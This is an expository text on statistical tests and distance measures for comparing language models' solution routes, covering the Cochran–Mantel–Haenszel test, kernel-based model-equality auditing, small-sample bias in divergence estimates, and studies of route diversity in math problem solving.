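
The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test compares the models within each problem and then adds up the differences. In medicine, where it is widely used, the separate tables often come from different hospitals or age groups. Glimm (2026), in *The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test as a test of the average treatment effect*, writes the statistic in a form that shows what it measures. For two routes, and equal numbers of samples from both models, it is

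X² = ¼ [Σ nₖ(aₖ − bₖ)]² / Σ [nₖ² pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(nₖ − 1)].

On problem k, nₖ is the total number of solutions from both models, aₖ and bₖ are the shares of A's and B's solutions that take route 1, and pₖ is the share for the two models combined. The sum in the numerator keeps the sign of each difference. In the example of opposite preferences, the differences are 0.6 and −0.6, so the statistic is zero, as in the pooled test. If A had favoured route 1 by 24 to 6 on both problems and B had favoured route 2 by the same margin, the statistic would have been 42.5.

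The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test is far more powerful than summing Pearson's statistics across problems when small differences all point the same way. Suppose that on each of twenty problems, model A uses casework in 17 of 30 solutions and model B in 13 of 30. Pearson's statistic is only 1.07 on each problem. The twenty statistics sum to 21.3 with twenty degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.38. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistic is 21.0 with one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 5 in a million.

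The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test also works better with few samples per problem. *Multiscale Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel Scanning for Conditional Dependency* (2026) cites Mantel and Fleiss's condition that the chi-squared approximation is accurate if the difference between observed and expected counts, summed over all the tables, can exceed 5. Suppose each model solves every problem twice and the four solutions always split evenly between two routes. The number of model A's solutions on one route can then differ from its expected value by at most one. Six such problems would therefore meet the condition, whereas Pearson's test would be useless on any one of them.

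When sample counts are unequal, the test weights each problem by the product of the two models' sample counts divided by their sum. A problem with thirty samples from A but only ten usable ones from B counts half as much as one with thirty from each. The test remains valid for the hypothesis that the models are equal on every problem, but Glimm points out that the weighted sum across problems no longer estimates the ordinary average difference unless the difference is the same on all problems.

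Glimm also shows that, with equal numbers in both groups, the test can be used for the weaker hypothesis that the differences average out to zero. In large samples, it rejects at the stated rate even if the differences vary from problem to problem. That result applies to trials where the number of patients in each stratum is random. An analyst of routes usually fixes the number of samples per problem, and the test then rejects too rarely. In the pattern of opposite preferences, with true probabilities of 80% and 20%, a test at the 5% level would reject only about 1.4% of the time. Neither result covers new problems, because thirty samples on one problem contain little information about how the models would differ on another.

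Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) used the test in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. They gave six language models five letter-counting tasks, such as counting the w's in "waspbewwy", and ran each task 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with high reasoning effort. Without reasoning, accuracy ranged from 53% on one task to 100% on another, so they compared the two settings within each task before combining the results. The test suits this experiment because a correct answer means the same thing on every task. In 18 of the 30 combinations of model and task, accuracy was 100% in both settings, so those combinations added nothing to the statistic. Two models never made a mistake, and Halimeh and colleagues reported them as untestable rather than as unaffected by reasoning. Similarly, a problem on which both models always take the same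 route suggests that they are similar but adds nothing to a test for differences.

*Average Partial Association in Three-Way Contingency Tables* (Landis, Heyman and Koch, 1978) is the standard reference for the generalised Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which allows more than two routes or models. For each route, the test sums the differences between A's observed and expected counts over all the problems. The statistic combines these sums, allowing for their variances and correlations. With two models and three routes, it has two degrees of freedom, however many problems there are. For a single problem with N solutions, it equals Pearson's statistic multiplied by (N − 1)/N, so the cube problem gives 5.41 instead of 5.5. Routes have no natural order, so the version for unordered categories is the relevant one. R's mantelhaen.test function computes this version, according to StatsDirect's *Generalised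 Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel tests*.

Both forms require the labels to mean the same thing on every problem. In the example of opposite preferences, swapping the names of the two routes on the second problem changes the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistic from 0 to 42.5, even though the solutions are the same. If the labels are specific to each problem, the result is arbitrary because it depends on the arbitrary order of the labels.

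### Routes defined separately on each problem

Pearson's statistic does not depend on the names or order of the routes, so an analyst with problem-specific labels can calculate it for each problem and add up the results. The null hypothesis is that A and B have equal route distributions on every tested problem. This is a form of conditional independence, because knowing a solution's route would not help identify which model wrote it once the problem is known. Kim and Agresti (1997) discuss such tests for sparse tables in *Nearly exact tests of conditional independence and marginal homogeneity*.

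If the counts are large, the sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom added up over all the problems. More often some routes are rare, and a permutation test is safer. The analyst shuffles the labels A and B among the solutions to each problem separately, then recalculates the sum. Repeating this many times gives the p-value in the usual way.

The shuffling must be done within each problem. Under the null hypothesis, any solution to the cube problem could equally well have come from either model, but it could not have been a solution to a geometry problem. Shuffling within problems also preserves each model's sample count on each problem, so unequal counts do not create false differences.

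The sum can reveal a difference that no single problem establishes. If ten problems had the same counts as the cube problem, each would have a p-value of 0.064, but their statistics would sum to 55 with twenty degrees of freedom, for a p-value of about 0.00004. However, problems without any difference add noise, and so do problems with many rare routes, since each extra route adds about one to the expected value of the sum and about two to its variance. If the labels have the same meaning across problems and the differences are likely to run in one direction, the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test is the better choice.

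Halimeh and colleagues likewise shuffled labels within each task 20,000 times, whether the counts were large or small. They argue that choosing a test based on the size of the counts would mean choosing it after seeing the data. That is a good reason to use permutation throughout, especially as it takes very little computing time.

### Correcting for many tests

The summed test assesses whether the models differ on any of the problems. Finding out which ones requires testing each problem separately. With twenty problems, each tested at the 5% level, two models with identical route distributions on all of them would produce one false rejection on average, and there would be about a 64% chance of at least one.

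The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Suppose five problems have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.400. At the 5% level, the threshold is 0.05/5 = 0.01, and only the first problem is significant. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The second p-value, 0.011, is below 0.0125, but the third is above 0.0167, so two problems are significant. Both methods keep the probability of any false rejection to at most 5%. Holm's method never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity.

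The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of false rejections among all rejections. It finds the largest p-value that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests, then rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. In the example, the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.035, is below 0.05 × 4/5 = 0.04, so the procedure rejects equality for four problems. It is suitable for choosing problems to examine more closely. Holm's method or the summed test is more appropriate for refuting the claim that the models are equal on every problem, because a single false rejection would then mislead.

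The analyst also has to decide which tests to correct together. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), which compares models' responses to questionnaires in Chinese and English, corrects its tests of the scores separately from its tests of whether a model gave a usable answer. Comparisons of several pairs of models on the same problems would normally count as one group, and so would tests using different ways of merging routes, if the analyst reports more than one.

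Small samples or too few shuffles can make rejection impossible after correction. With four samples per model and two routes, the smallest possible exact p-value is 0.029, which already fails the Bonferroni threshold for two problems. With 9,999 shuffles, no p-value can be below 0.0001, so no result could pass a Bonferroni correction for 600 problems.

### Model Equality Testing

The test that Gao and colleagues used to audit commercial services relies on a kernel, a function k(y, y′) that measures the similarity of two outputs. The distance between models A and B on a problem, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

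E[k(y, y′), both from A] + E[k(y, y′), both from B] − 2 E[k(y, y′), one from each],

where E stands for the average over random samples. If A and B have the same distribution, outputs are as similar across models as within them and the distance is zero.

Now let the kernel be 1 when two solutions take the same route and 0 otherwise. The first term becomes the probability that two samples from A take the same route, or A's self-agreement. If A uses route r with probability p(r) and B with probability q(r), this is Σ p(r)². The second term is Σ q(r)², and the average in the third is the cross-model agreement, Σ p(r)q(r). The distance is therefore

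Σ p(r)² + Σ q(r)² − 2 Σ p(r)q(r) = Σ [p(r) − q(r)]²,

the squared distance between the two sets of route frequencies. For the cube problem, putting in the observed shares gives 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. The estimate from pairs of different samples is lower. Among such pairs, A agrees with itself 44.1% of the time, B agrees with itself 35.9% of the time, and A agrees with B 35.0% of the time, which gives 0.441 + 0.359 − 0.700 = 0.10. The first figure is higher because it compares each solution with itself as well, which inflates the distance in small samples.

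A permutation test of the cube counts gives a p-value of 0.041 with this distance and 0.075 with Pearson's statistic. Both tests are valid, but they weight the routes differently. Pearson's statistic divides by the expected counts, so inclusion–exclusion, the rarest route, accounts for 18% of it, compared with only 7% of the squared distance of 0.14. Many shuffles therefore have a large Pearson's statistic mainly because they split the nine uses of inclusion–exclusion unevenly, but few of these have a large squared distance. An analyst who expects models to differ in their main routes has some reason to choose the squared distance, while one who cares about rare routes should choose Pearson's statistic. In either case, the analyst has to choose before seeing the counts.

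Gao and colleagues compare outputs only when they respond to the same prompt. Their statistic averages these distances over prompts, so opposite preferences do not cancel. In the example of opposite preferences, the squared distance is 0.72 on each problem, so the average is also 0.72. Their permutation procedure shuffles all the samples together, which is reasonable because they draw the prompts at random for each model. When the number of samples per problem is fixed, shuffling within problems matches the design better.

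### Full text and routes

For full text, the choice of kernel largely determined the power of the test. With a kernel that registers only exact matches, the statistic compares counts in the classical way, with each distinct text as its own category. Two continuations of a Wikipedia passage are hardly ever identical, so most categories contain a single text. On passages in five languages, the test with this kernel detected 4–5% of the cases in which Gao and colleagues had watermarked a model or stored its weights at lower precision, about what chance would produce. With a kernel that counts the positions at which two texts have the same token, or piece of a word, it detected 79–100% of them. The exact-match kernel works well on route labels, because many solutions share a route and matches are therefore common.

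Gao and colleagues report a median power of 77.4% for the second kernel at ten samples per prompt, but power varied widely. For storage in 8-bit precision, it was 100% on Llama-3 70B but only 8% on Llama-3.1 8B. When one model replaced another, the test missed replacements only between Llama models, where power ranged from 53% to 100% depending on the pair and on which model served as the reference. These figures don't show how many samples a comparison of routes would need, because two models can differ greatly in wording but very little in their choice of routes.

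*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found the test somewhat less reliable on newer models. The researchers ran it on three services that used the advertised model and three that substituted another. The test wrongly flagged genuine services in 4.67% of trials, close to the intended 5%, but missed 18.67% of the substitutions. The researchers suggest that it fails when the substitute writes much like the original, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the test missed 18% of the trials in which GLM-4-9B, a small model from another developer, replaced GPT-5.

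Later tests tend to use more information from the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a service with a reference model that the auditor can run in full. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the auditor takes one response per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the reference model, then checks whether the service's responses rank among the reference model's as they would if the same model had produced them all. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requests a single token and compares the probabilities that two services report for it. These methods are useful for detecting any change in a model, but they measure properties that are not directly connected to the choice of route.

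It is hardly worth testing whether two different models produce the same distribution of full text, because a large enough sample will almost certainly show that they don't. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) compares model-written and human text using a million samples in each set, and its researchers expected nearly every difference to be significant, however trivial. To learn whether two models reason alike, the analyst therefore has to test route labels instead of text. Gao and colleagues note that a coarse kernel can give a distance of zero for distributions that differ. This is a weakness in a test meant to detect any change, but a comparison of routes needs to ignore differences in text that don't change the route.

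Even when a test compares routes, a large enough sample can make a negligible difference statistically significant. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two wordings that few users would regard as different questions. The only possible answers were yes and no. With 168,700 samples of each wording, the share of yes answers was about 87% for one and 95% for the other, and Fisher's exact test gave a p-value of practically zero.

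Acharyya and colleagues propose replacing the single null distribution with a set of them. The analyst writes several versions of the prompt that should be equivalent, estimates the model's distribution for each, and rejects the null only if the new distribution is far enough from the closest estimate. Acharyya and colleagues prove that the test works in large samples when there are two possible answers, though its power falls as the number of versions grows, because one of the estimates may be close to the new distribution by chance. For solution routes, the test would treat model B as different from model A only if B's distribution lay outside the range that A covers across rewordings of the problem.

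## Distances between route distributions and their bias in small samples

Pearson's test gave a p-value of 0.064 for the cube problem. If each model had solved the problem sixty times instead of thirty, with the same proportions of routes, the statistic would have doubled to 11 and the p-value would have fallen to 0.004, even though the difference between the models would have been the same. A large enough sample can make even a negligible difference significant, as Acharyya and colleagues found with their two wordings of one question.

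A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data, so it doesn't measure how different two models are. For that we need a distance between their route distributions, but distances calculated from a few samples are too large on average.

### Four measures

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' shares. For the cube problem it is

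½ (|0.6 − 0.3| + |0.3 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.2|) = 0.30.

Model A would have to move 30% of its solutions to other routes to match model B. The distance is also the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any set of routes. Here the set with the largest difference contains only the bijection. If a coin toss picked the model and we saw one of its solutions, we could guess the model correctly 65% of the time (½ + ½ × 0.30), provided the observed shares were the true ones.

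Jensen–Shannon divergence uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p ln p, which measures how unpredictable a model's route is. Entropy is zero if the model always takes the same route and highest if it takes all routes equally often. The divergence is the entropy of the average of the two distributions minus the average of their entropies. For the cube problem, this gives

1.0104 − ½ (0.8979 + 1.0297) = 0.0466 nats,

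where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 give 0.067 bits instead. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) explains the divergence as the amount by which one draw reduces our uncertainty about which distribution it came from. With two equally likely models we start with one bit of uncertainty, and reading the route of one solution removes about 7% of it. *Detecting dynamical changes in time series by using the Jensen Shannon Divergence* (2017) notes that the divergence is the square of a metric. Its square root therefore obeys the triangle inequality, which makes the root more suitable for drawing maps of many models.

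The squared Euclidean distance, Σ (p − q)², is 0.14 for the cube problem. This distance depends heavily on how concentrated the distributions are. Two models that share no routes have a squared distance of 2 if each always takes a single route, but only 0.2 if each spreads its solutions evenly over ten routes.

The Morisita–Horn overlap, which ecologists use to compare the species in two habitats, removes this dependence. It is

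2 Σ pq / (Σ p² + Σ q²) = 0.70/0.84 = 0.833,

or the cross-model agreement divided by the average self-agreement. It is 0 if the models share no routes, however many each of them has, and 1 if their distributions are identical.

The choice between these measures depends mostly on how much rare routes matter. Changing a route's share from 1% to 3% adds about twenty times as much to the Jensen–Shannon divergence as changing it from 40% to 42%. Both changes count equally in total variation and squared distance. The Morisita–Horn overlap depends mainly on the common routes, because it is computed from squares and products of the shares.

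### The divergence behind G

The likelihood-ratio statistic G is the Jensen–Shannon divergence multiplied by twice the total number of samples. To see this, recall that G is twice the sum of O × ln(O/E). With n samples from each model, model A's observed count on a route is np̂, where p̂ is its observed share. The expected count is nm̂, where m̂ is the average of the two models' shares. Therefore

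G = 2n Σ [p̂ ln(p̂/m̂) + q̂ ln(q̂/m̂)].

The sum is twice the divergence, and 2n is the total number of samples N, so G = 2N × divergence. For the cube problem, G = 2 × 60 × 0.0466 = 5.59. The identity also holds for unequal sample sizes if the divergence weights each model by its share of the samples.

Geneticists have long used the same identity. *DNA Segmentation as A Model Selection Process* compares the composition of a DNA sequence on either side of a possible cut and uses 2N times the divergence as a likelihood-ratio statistic. *Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues, 2002) derives approximations for the mean, variance and distribution of the divergence in random sequences, where any apparent difference is due to chance.

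### Why the estimates are too large

Suppose two models have the same route distribution, and each solves the problem thirty times. Their observed shares will almost never match exactly. Any mismatch increases the distance, no matter which model used the route more often, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling. A distance calculated from observed shares in place of true ones is called a plug-in estimate, and it is biased upward.

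Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*, derive the bias of the squared distance in two lines. The average of a squared random quantity is the square of its average plus its variance. Applied to each difference between shares, this gives

E[Σ (p̂ − q̂)²] = Σ (p − q)² + Σ Var(p̂ − q̂).

The last term is the bias. With thirty samples per model, it would be 0.041 if both models truly used the three routes in the cube problem's pooled shares of 45%, 40% and 15%. Green and colleagues stress that this bias is separate from statistical significance. Small samples make it harder to establish that two groups differ, but they also inflate the reported size of the difference, whether or not a test finds it significant.

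For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the bias comes from entropy. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives it with a second-order Taylor expansion. Close to the true distribution,

H(p̂) ≈ H(p) − Σ (1 + ln p)(p̂ − p) − ½ Σ (p̂ − p)²/p.

The middle term averages to zero because p̂ equals p on average. In the last term, (p̂ − p)² averages p(1 − p)/n, so with K routes the whole term averages −½ Σ (1 − p)/n, which is −(K − 1)/(2n). On average, observed entropy is too low by about (K − 1)/(2n), because a small sample looks less varied than the distribution it came from.

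If the two models are identical, each model's entropy is too low by (K − 1)/(2n), or (K − 1)/N. The entropy of the pooled solutions is too low by half as much, (K − 1)/(2N), because the pool has twice as many solutions. The difference between these two biases, (K − 1)/(2N), is the expected divergence. For the cube problem, this is 2/120, or about 0.017 nats, more than a third of the observed 0.0466. G gives the same result, because the divergence is G/(2N) and G averages about K − 1 under the null hypothesis.

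The bias depends as much on the number of routes as on the number of samples. If a judge had divided the sixty solutions among ten routes, two identical models would show a divergence of roughly 9/120 = 0.075 nats, more than the observed difference between A and B. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) likewise found that entropy estimates fell further below the true value for distributions with more categories, in simulations with up to 20,000 samples.

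The formula also assumes a fixed list of routes. If new rare routes keep appearing as the sample grows, the bias shrinks more slowly than 1/N. *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* (2015) examines this case by drawing two samples from one distribution, so the whole expected divergence is bias. The bias is roughly proportional to the number of distinct symbols seen divided by the sample size.

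### Correcting the estimates

The squared distance can be corrected exactly. Green and colleagues estimate the variances from the data and subtract them. The estimated variance of an observed share is p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1). Summed over the routes, this gives 0.54/29 for model A and 0.62/29 for model B, or 0.04 in total. The corrected distance is 0.14 − 0.04 = 0.10, the same as the earlier figure from pairs of different samples.

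Using the same pairs also removes the main source of bias in the Morisita–Horn overlap. Replacing the self-agreements of 0.46 and 0.38 with 0.441 and 0.359 raises the overlap from 0.833 to 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. Some bias remains because the overlap is a ratio of two estimates.

A corrected squared distance can be negative. If both models had used the three routes 15, 12 and 3 times, the estimate would be −0.04. An analyst who averages over many problems should keep negative values, since replacing them with zero would bring back part of the upward bias. Green and colleagues found that the corrected ordinary distance, obtained by taking the square root, is still slightly biased, and that its estimates form two separate clusters when the true distance is near zero.

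The simplest correction for the Jensen–Shannon divergence is to subtract (K − 1)/(2N), which leaves about 0.030 nats. Another is the jackknife, which recalculates the divergence with each solution left out in turn and uses the changes to estimate the bias. According to *Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2024), this reduces the bias from order 1/N to order 1/N², so doubling the samples cuts the remaining bias to about a quarter instead of a half.

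The estimates are still imprecise: the standard error of the corrected squared distance for the cube problem is about 0.11, as large as the estimate. Averaging over many problems reduces this noise but not the bias of an uncorrected estimate. Over a thousand problems like this one, the average plug-in distance between identical models would still be 0.04, with a misleadingly small standard error.

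### Bootstrap and permutation

Many analysts would put a bootstrap interval around a distance, but a simple one is centred even further from the truth than the original estimate. The bootstrap repeatedly draws thirty solutions at random, with replacement, from model A's thirty, does the same for model B, and recalculates the distance. This treats the observed shares as the true ones, so the observed squared distance of 0.14, which already contains the bias, becomes the true distance for the resampling. Resampling adds another 0.04, so the recalculated distances average about 0.18. Even if the models were identical, an interval taken from these distances would usually exclude zero.

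The bootstrap can still measure the bias. Resampling raises the distance from 0.14 to 0.18, and subtracting this rise of 0.04 from the original estimate gives 0.10 again. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* proposes this kind of correction for the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Accurate confidence intervals are hard to construct even around a corrected estimate. Green and colleagues found that 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true distance more than 95% of the time, especially when the distance was small. They recommend the jackknife, which did better, but its intervals also contained the true distance too often when it was small. Part of the difficulty may be that the estimate follows a different distribution when the true distance is zero. *Jensen-Shannon Divergence* finds that, in large samples, the estimate's distribution is chi-squared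 if the two distributions being compared are equal but normal if they differ.

A permutation reference avoids the problem. Shuffling the labels A and B makes the true distance between the groups zero while keeping the route totals and sample sizes the same, so any distance that remains is sampling noise. For the cube problem, the squared distance averages 0.042 after shuffling, and the total variation distance averages 0.14. The observed values, 0.14 and 0.30 respectively, should be compared with these averages instead of zero.

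| Measure | Plug-in estimate | Average for identical models | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.30 | 0.14 | No simple correction |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.0466 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Squared Euclidean distance | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Morisita–Horn overlap | 0.833 | 0.95 | 0.875 |

Subtracting 0.14 from the total variation distance of 0.30 would overcorrect for bias. When two shares are almost equal, a sampling error in either direction increases the absolute difference between them. When they are far apart, errors increase it about as often as they decrease it, so most of the bias disappears. If the true shares were those observed for A and B, the total variation distance in samples of thirty would average about 0.31, a bias of only 0.01. The squared distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence each have nearly the same bias whether the shares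 are close or far apart, so subtraction works for them. For total variation, it is better to report the distance and the permutation average side by side.

### When the bias changes the conclusion

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, showed that this bias can reverse a historical finding. They studied speeches in the US Congress from 1873 to 2016 and asked how easily an observer could tell a speaker's party from a single phrase. Although their data contained 287 million uses of phrases, these were spread over 508,352 different phrases, so one party or the other used many of them more often by chance. Uncorrected estimates implied that the parties' language differed no more in recent years than in the past. With a correction, the probability of identifying a speaker's party from a one-minute speech was 54% in 1873–75 and 57% in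 1989–90, then rose to 73% by 2007–09.

One of their corrections resembles the use of distinct pairs. They estimated how partisan a phrase is from the speeches of everyone except the speaker being examined, so that a speaker's own word choices don't affect the measure used to judge them. They also reassigned party labels at random, which makes the true difference zero, and treated any remaining difference as a measure of bias.

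Unequal sample sizes can distort even a ranking of distances. Green and colleagues compared random groups of Twitter users, first split 50–50 and then 90–10, with the same total number of users. The true difference was zero in both cases, but the uneven split gave larger distances, and the ratio between the distances from the two splits hardly changed as the total rose from 200 to 10,000. The same would happen with models, because the bias of the squared distance is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the two models' sample sizes. The bias is therefore about 2.8 times as large with 54 and 6 samples as with 30 and 30. A model that often fails has fewer correct solutions to compare, so it will appear further from all the others.

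A similar caution applies to part of the study by Song and colleagues. They gave models competition problems and altered versions, some of which required a different approach, and compared the mix of problem-solving moves in the solutions. For four models that write long solutions, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and the harder version was 0.065–0.072 bits over whole solutions and 0.190–0.210 bits over the first five steps. Five steps contain few moves to count, and small samples alone would push the divergence up, so the higher figure may not mean that the solutions differ most at the start.

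The main comparison is safer because the harder versions produced larger divergences than versions that kept the original approach, even over the first five steps, where the amount of data was about the same. Comparing models would be riskier. Two older models had divergences of 0.231 and 0.253 bits over whole solutions, but most of their solutions had five steps or fewer.

### Distances between models and students

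Asano, Litman and Walker (2025), in *Can LLMs simulate the same correct solutions to free-response math problems*, used total variation distance to compare the routes of models with those of students. Undergraduates, alone or in pairs, taught ratio problems to a conversational robot. Their 39 dialogues contained 404 solutions to 13 tasks, and annotators sorted these solutions by the underlying formula. The three main models were GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma 3 12B. Asano and colleagues tried 14 ways of getting varied solutions from them, including generating ten solutions per task at each of two temperature settings. They kept only correct solutions.

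The average distance from the students ranged from 0.20 to 0.67, depending on the model and method. With plain temperature sampling, it was between 0.44 and 0.54. To judge these figures, we need to know what distance we would measure for a model with exactly the students' route distribution.

Problem 1 Step 2 asks how large an area three fluid ounces of paint will cover. Among the students' correct solutions, 78.4% multiplied by the ratio from the previous step, 16.2% worked out the multiplier from another pair of numbers, and 5.4% set up an equation. These shares match 29, 6 and 2 of 37 dialogues, many of which involved two students. Suppose a model with the same distribution produced ten solutions. The difference between the two observed shares of a route has a standard deviation of √[p(1 − p)(1/10 + 1/37)], which is 0.147, 0.131 and 0.081 for the three routes. Under a normal approximation,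 the average absolute difference is about 0.80 times the standard deviation. Half the sum of the three averages is the expected total variation distance, which is 0.14. An exact binomial calculation gives the same result.

A model that matched the students' distribution exactly would therefore appear to be 0.14 away from them on this problem. A model that always multiplied by the earlier ratio would be 0.22 away. Ten solutions to one problem are hardly enough to distinguish these two models. If we infer the students' counts from the published shares in the same way for all 13 tasks, the average distance between identical distributions would appear to be roughly 0.12.

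The distances for temperature sampling are about four times this level, so the conclusion that these models do not reproduce the students' distribution still holds. The bias of total variation shrinks as the true difference grows, so most of the 0.44–0.54 is probably real, apart from any errors in the labels. Those errors could be considerable, because agreement on the students' solutions was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.49) and a single author labelled all the models' solutions.

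The smallest distance, 0.20, means much less. It came from Gemma 3 with Tree of Thoughts, which prompts the model for several possible next steps at each point. Accuracy was 38%, and the method produced an average of 0.9 distinct correct solutions per task, so it found none on some tasks. Among the three main models, the smallest distance for any method with 100% accuracy was 0.40.

Asano and colleagues read the minimum distance of 0.20 as showing that, for every model and method, some route is at least 20% more or less likely than among students. Total variation guarantees a difference of that size only for a set of routes, not necessarily for any single one. In their worked example, GPT-4o-mini gave seven solutions to a problem about making punch. Its distance from the students is 0.62 (they print 0.597 because a student share of 0.238 appears as 0.283 in the calculation), but the largest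 difference for any single route is 0.476. With so few solutions, the distance on this problem would be about 0.24 even if the model and the students had identical distributions. This bias varies with the number of correct solutions a method yields, so gaps of a few hundredths between methods that yield different numbers are not a sound basis for ranking them.

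## Routes that one model shows and another does not

Instead of calculating a distance, an analyst might list the routes each model used and look for any that appear on only one list. Small samples often produce such differences by chance, so a route's absence from one list does not show that the model cannot use it.

Suppose two identical models each use some route with probability 0.05. The route is absent from ten samples of either model with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It therefore appears in one model's samples but not the other's in 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 48% of comparisons. With thirty samples per model, this still happens 34% of the time, and it takes 59 samples from a model to have a 95% chance of seeing the route. Mismatches are more common when there are several rare routes. If both models use one route 75% of the time and five others 5% of the time each, two sets of ten samples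 contain exactly the same routes in only about 4% of comparisons.

Unless its settings cut off unlikely words, a language model gives every continuation a positive probability, so in principle it could produce any route that fits within the length limit. Two such models would have the same set of possible routes, however much their frequencies differed. Saying that model B cannot use a route therefore has to mean that B uses it less often than some threshold. If a route is absent from n samples, the analyst can rule out probabilities above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. For thirty samples, the exact limit is 9.5%.

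### Asking for several routes at once

Yang and colleagues studied which routes models list on request. They chose 80 problems from the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME, a harder American competition. They sorted human solutions from Art of Problem Solving into 217 reference routes, an average of 2.7 per problem. Two pairs of coders independently sorted the solutions to 30 of the problems. Across both pairs, coders agreed on 93.3% of judgements about whether a route was present (Cohen's kappa 0.865).

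The four models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered every problem twice, once with a prompt that asked for a solution and once with a prompt that asked for multiple distinct strategies in a single answer. All the route counts come from the second prompt.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash then matched each listed solution to a reference route or marked it as new. They gave the same label to 85.4% of 924 solutions (kappa of 0.805), and people settled the disagreements. People also checked 261 solutions on which the two models had agreed and chose the same label for only 84.7% of them, so some errors that both models made probably remain in the counts. Some of the solutions came from GPT-5.4 itself and some from another model in the Gemini family, so the labelling could have favoured either of those models.

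Gemini produced 184 distinct valid routes, DeepSeek 152, GPT-5.4 151 and Claude 110. The table shows how many reference routes each model found, and how many valid routes the four models found outside the reference set.

| Domain | Problems | Reference routes | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | DeepSeek | Claude | Any of the four | New routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 14 | 37 | 25 | 29 | 25 | 27 | 36 | 3 |
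| Combinatorics | 19 | 43 | 21 | 25 | 23 | 17 | 32 | 20 |
| Geometry | 16 | 53 | 28 | 34 | 26 | 16 | 38 | 7 |
| Number theory | 15 | 45 | 28 | 31 | 29 | 19 | 37 | 4 |
| Probability | 16 | 39 | 28 | 31 | 25 | 21 | 32 | 16 |
| All | 80 | 217 | 130 | 150 | 128 | 100 | 175 | 50 |

Together the models found 97% of the reference routes in algebra but only 72% in geometry. Of the 50 new routes, 36 were in combinatorics and probability. The models' individual counts of new routes sum to 89, so at least two models found some of the same ones.

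It is sometimes hard to judge whether a route is new. On a problem about sets in which no two elements add up to a third, GPT-5.4 labelled one of Gemini's solutions as new, while Gemini 3.1 Flash matched it to a reference route. The human coders judged it new but similar to that reference route.

One query per problem is enough to compare the average number of routes that models list, because chance variation on individual problems partly averages out over 80 problems. Gemini listed 0.41 fewer valid routes per problem than the reference set contained (95% interval 0.20 to 0.64), and Claude listed 1.34 fewer (95% interval 1.06 to 1.63). But the comparison with people is uneven, because the reference set pools many solvers' work and each model answered each problem only once.

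The counts also depend on accuracy. Claude solved 76 of the 80 problems when asked for one solution, but gave at least one correct solution to only 69 when asked for several. On one geometry problem, it attempted a reference route but chose inconsistent points and got contradictory areas. The coders recognised the route but marked the solution invalid, so the route didn't count towards Claude's total.

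### What the repeated runs reveal

Yang and colleagues ran the second prompt two more times on 20 of the problems, four from each domain. The table shows how many distinct valid routes each model had found after each run and, in brackets, how many of those were among the 55 reference routes for these problems.

| Model | First run | After two runs | After three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 46 (35) | 52 (37) | 54 (39) |
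| DeepSeek | 35 (28) | 43 (36) | 46 (38) |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 (28) | 42 (34) | 44 (35) |
| Claude | 28 (25) | 30 (27) | 33 (30) |
| Sum | 144 | 167 | 177 |

Yang and colleagues call the totals of 144, 167 and 177 a union, but they are sums of the four models' separate counts, so they count a route four times if all four models found it. The third run added less to the total than the second, which suggests diminishing returns, but three runs are too few to show where the growth would stop.

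The reruns show that comparing individual lists is unreliable. DeepSeek's second run added eight routes to the 35 from its first. If the two runs were about equally long, the first also contained about eight routes missing from the second, so about 16 of the 43 routes appeared in only one of the two lists, even though both came from the same model. An analyst who saw this mismatch between two models could easily mistake it for a difference in ability.

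The ranking by breadth is more reliable. Claude's three runs together contained fewer routes than any other model's first run, and DeepSeek took three runs to list as many routes as Gemini listed in its first. With this prompt and these settings, Gemini probably lists more routes on these problems than the other models do.

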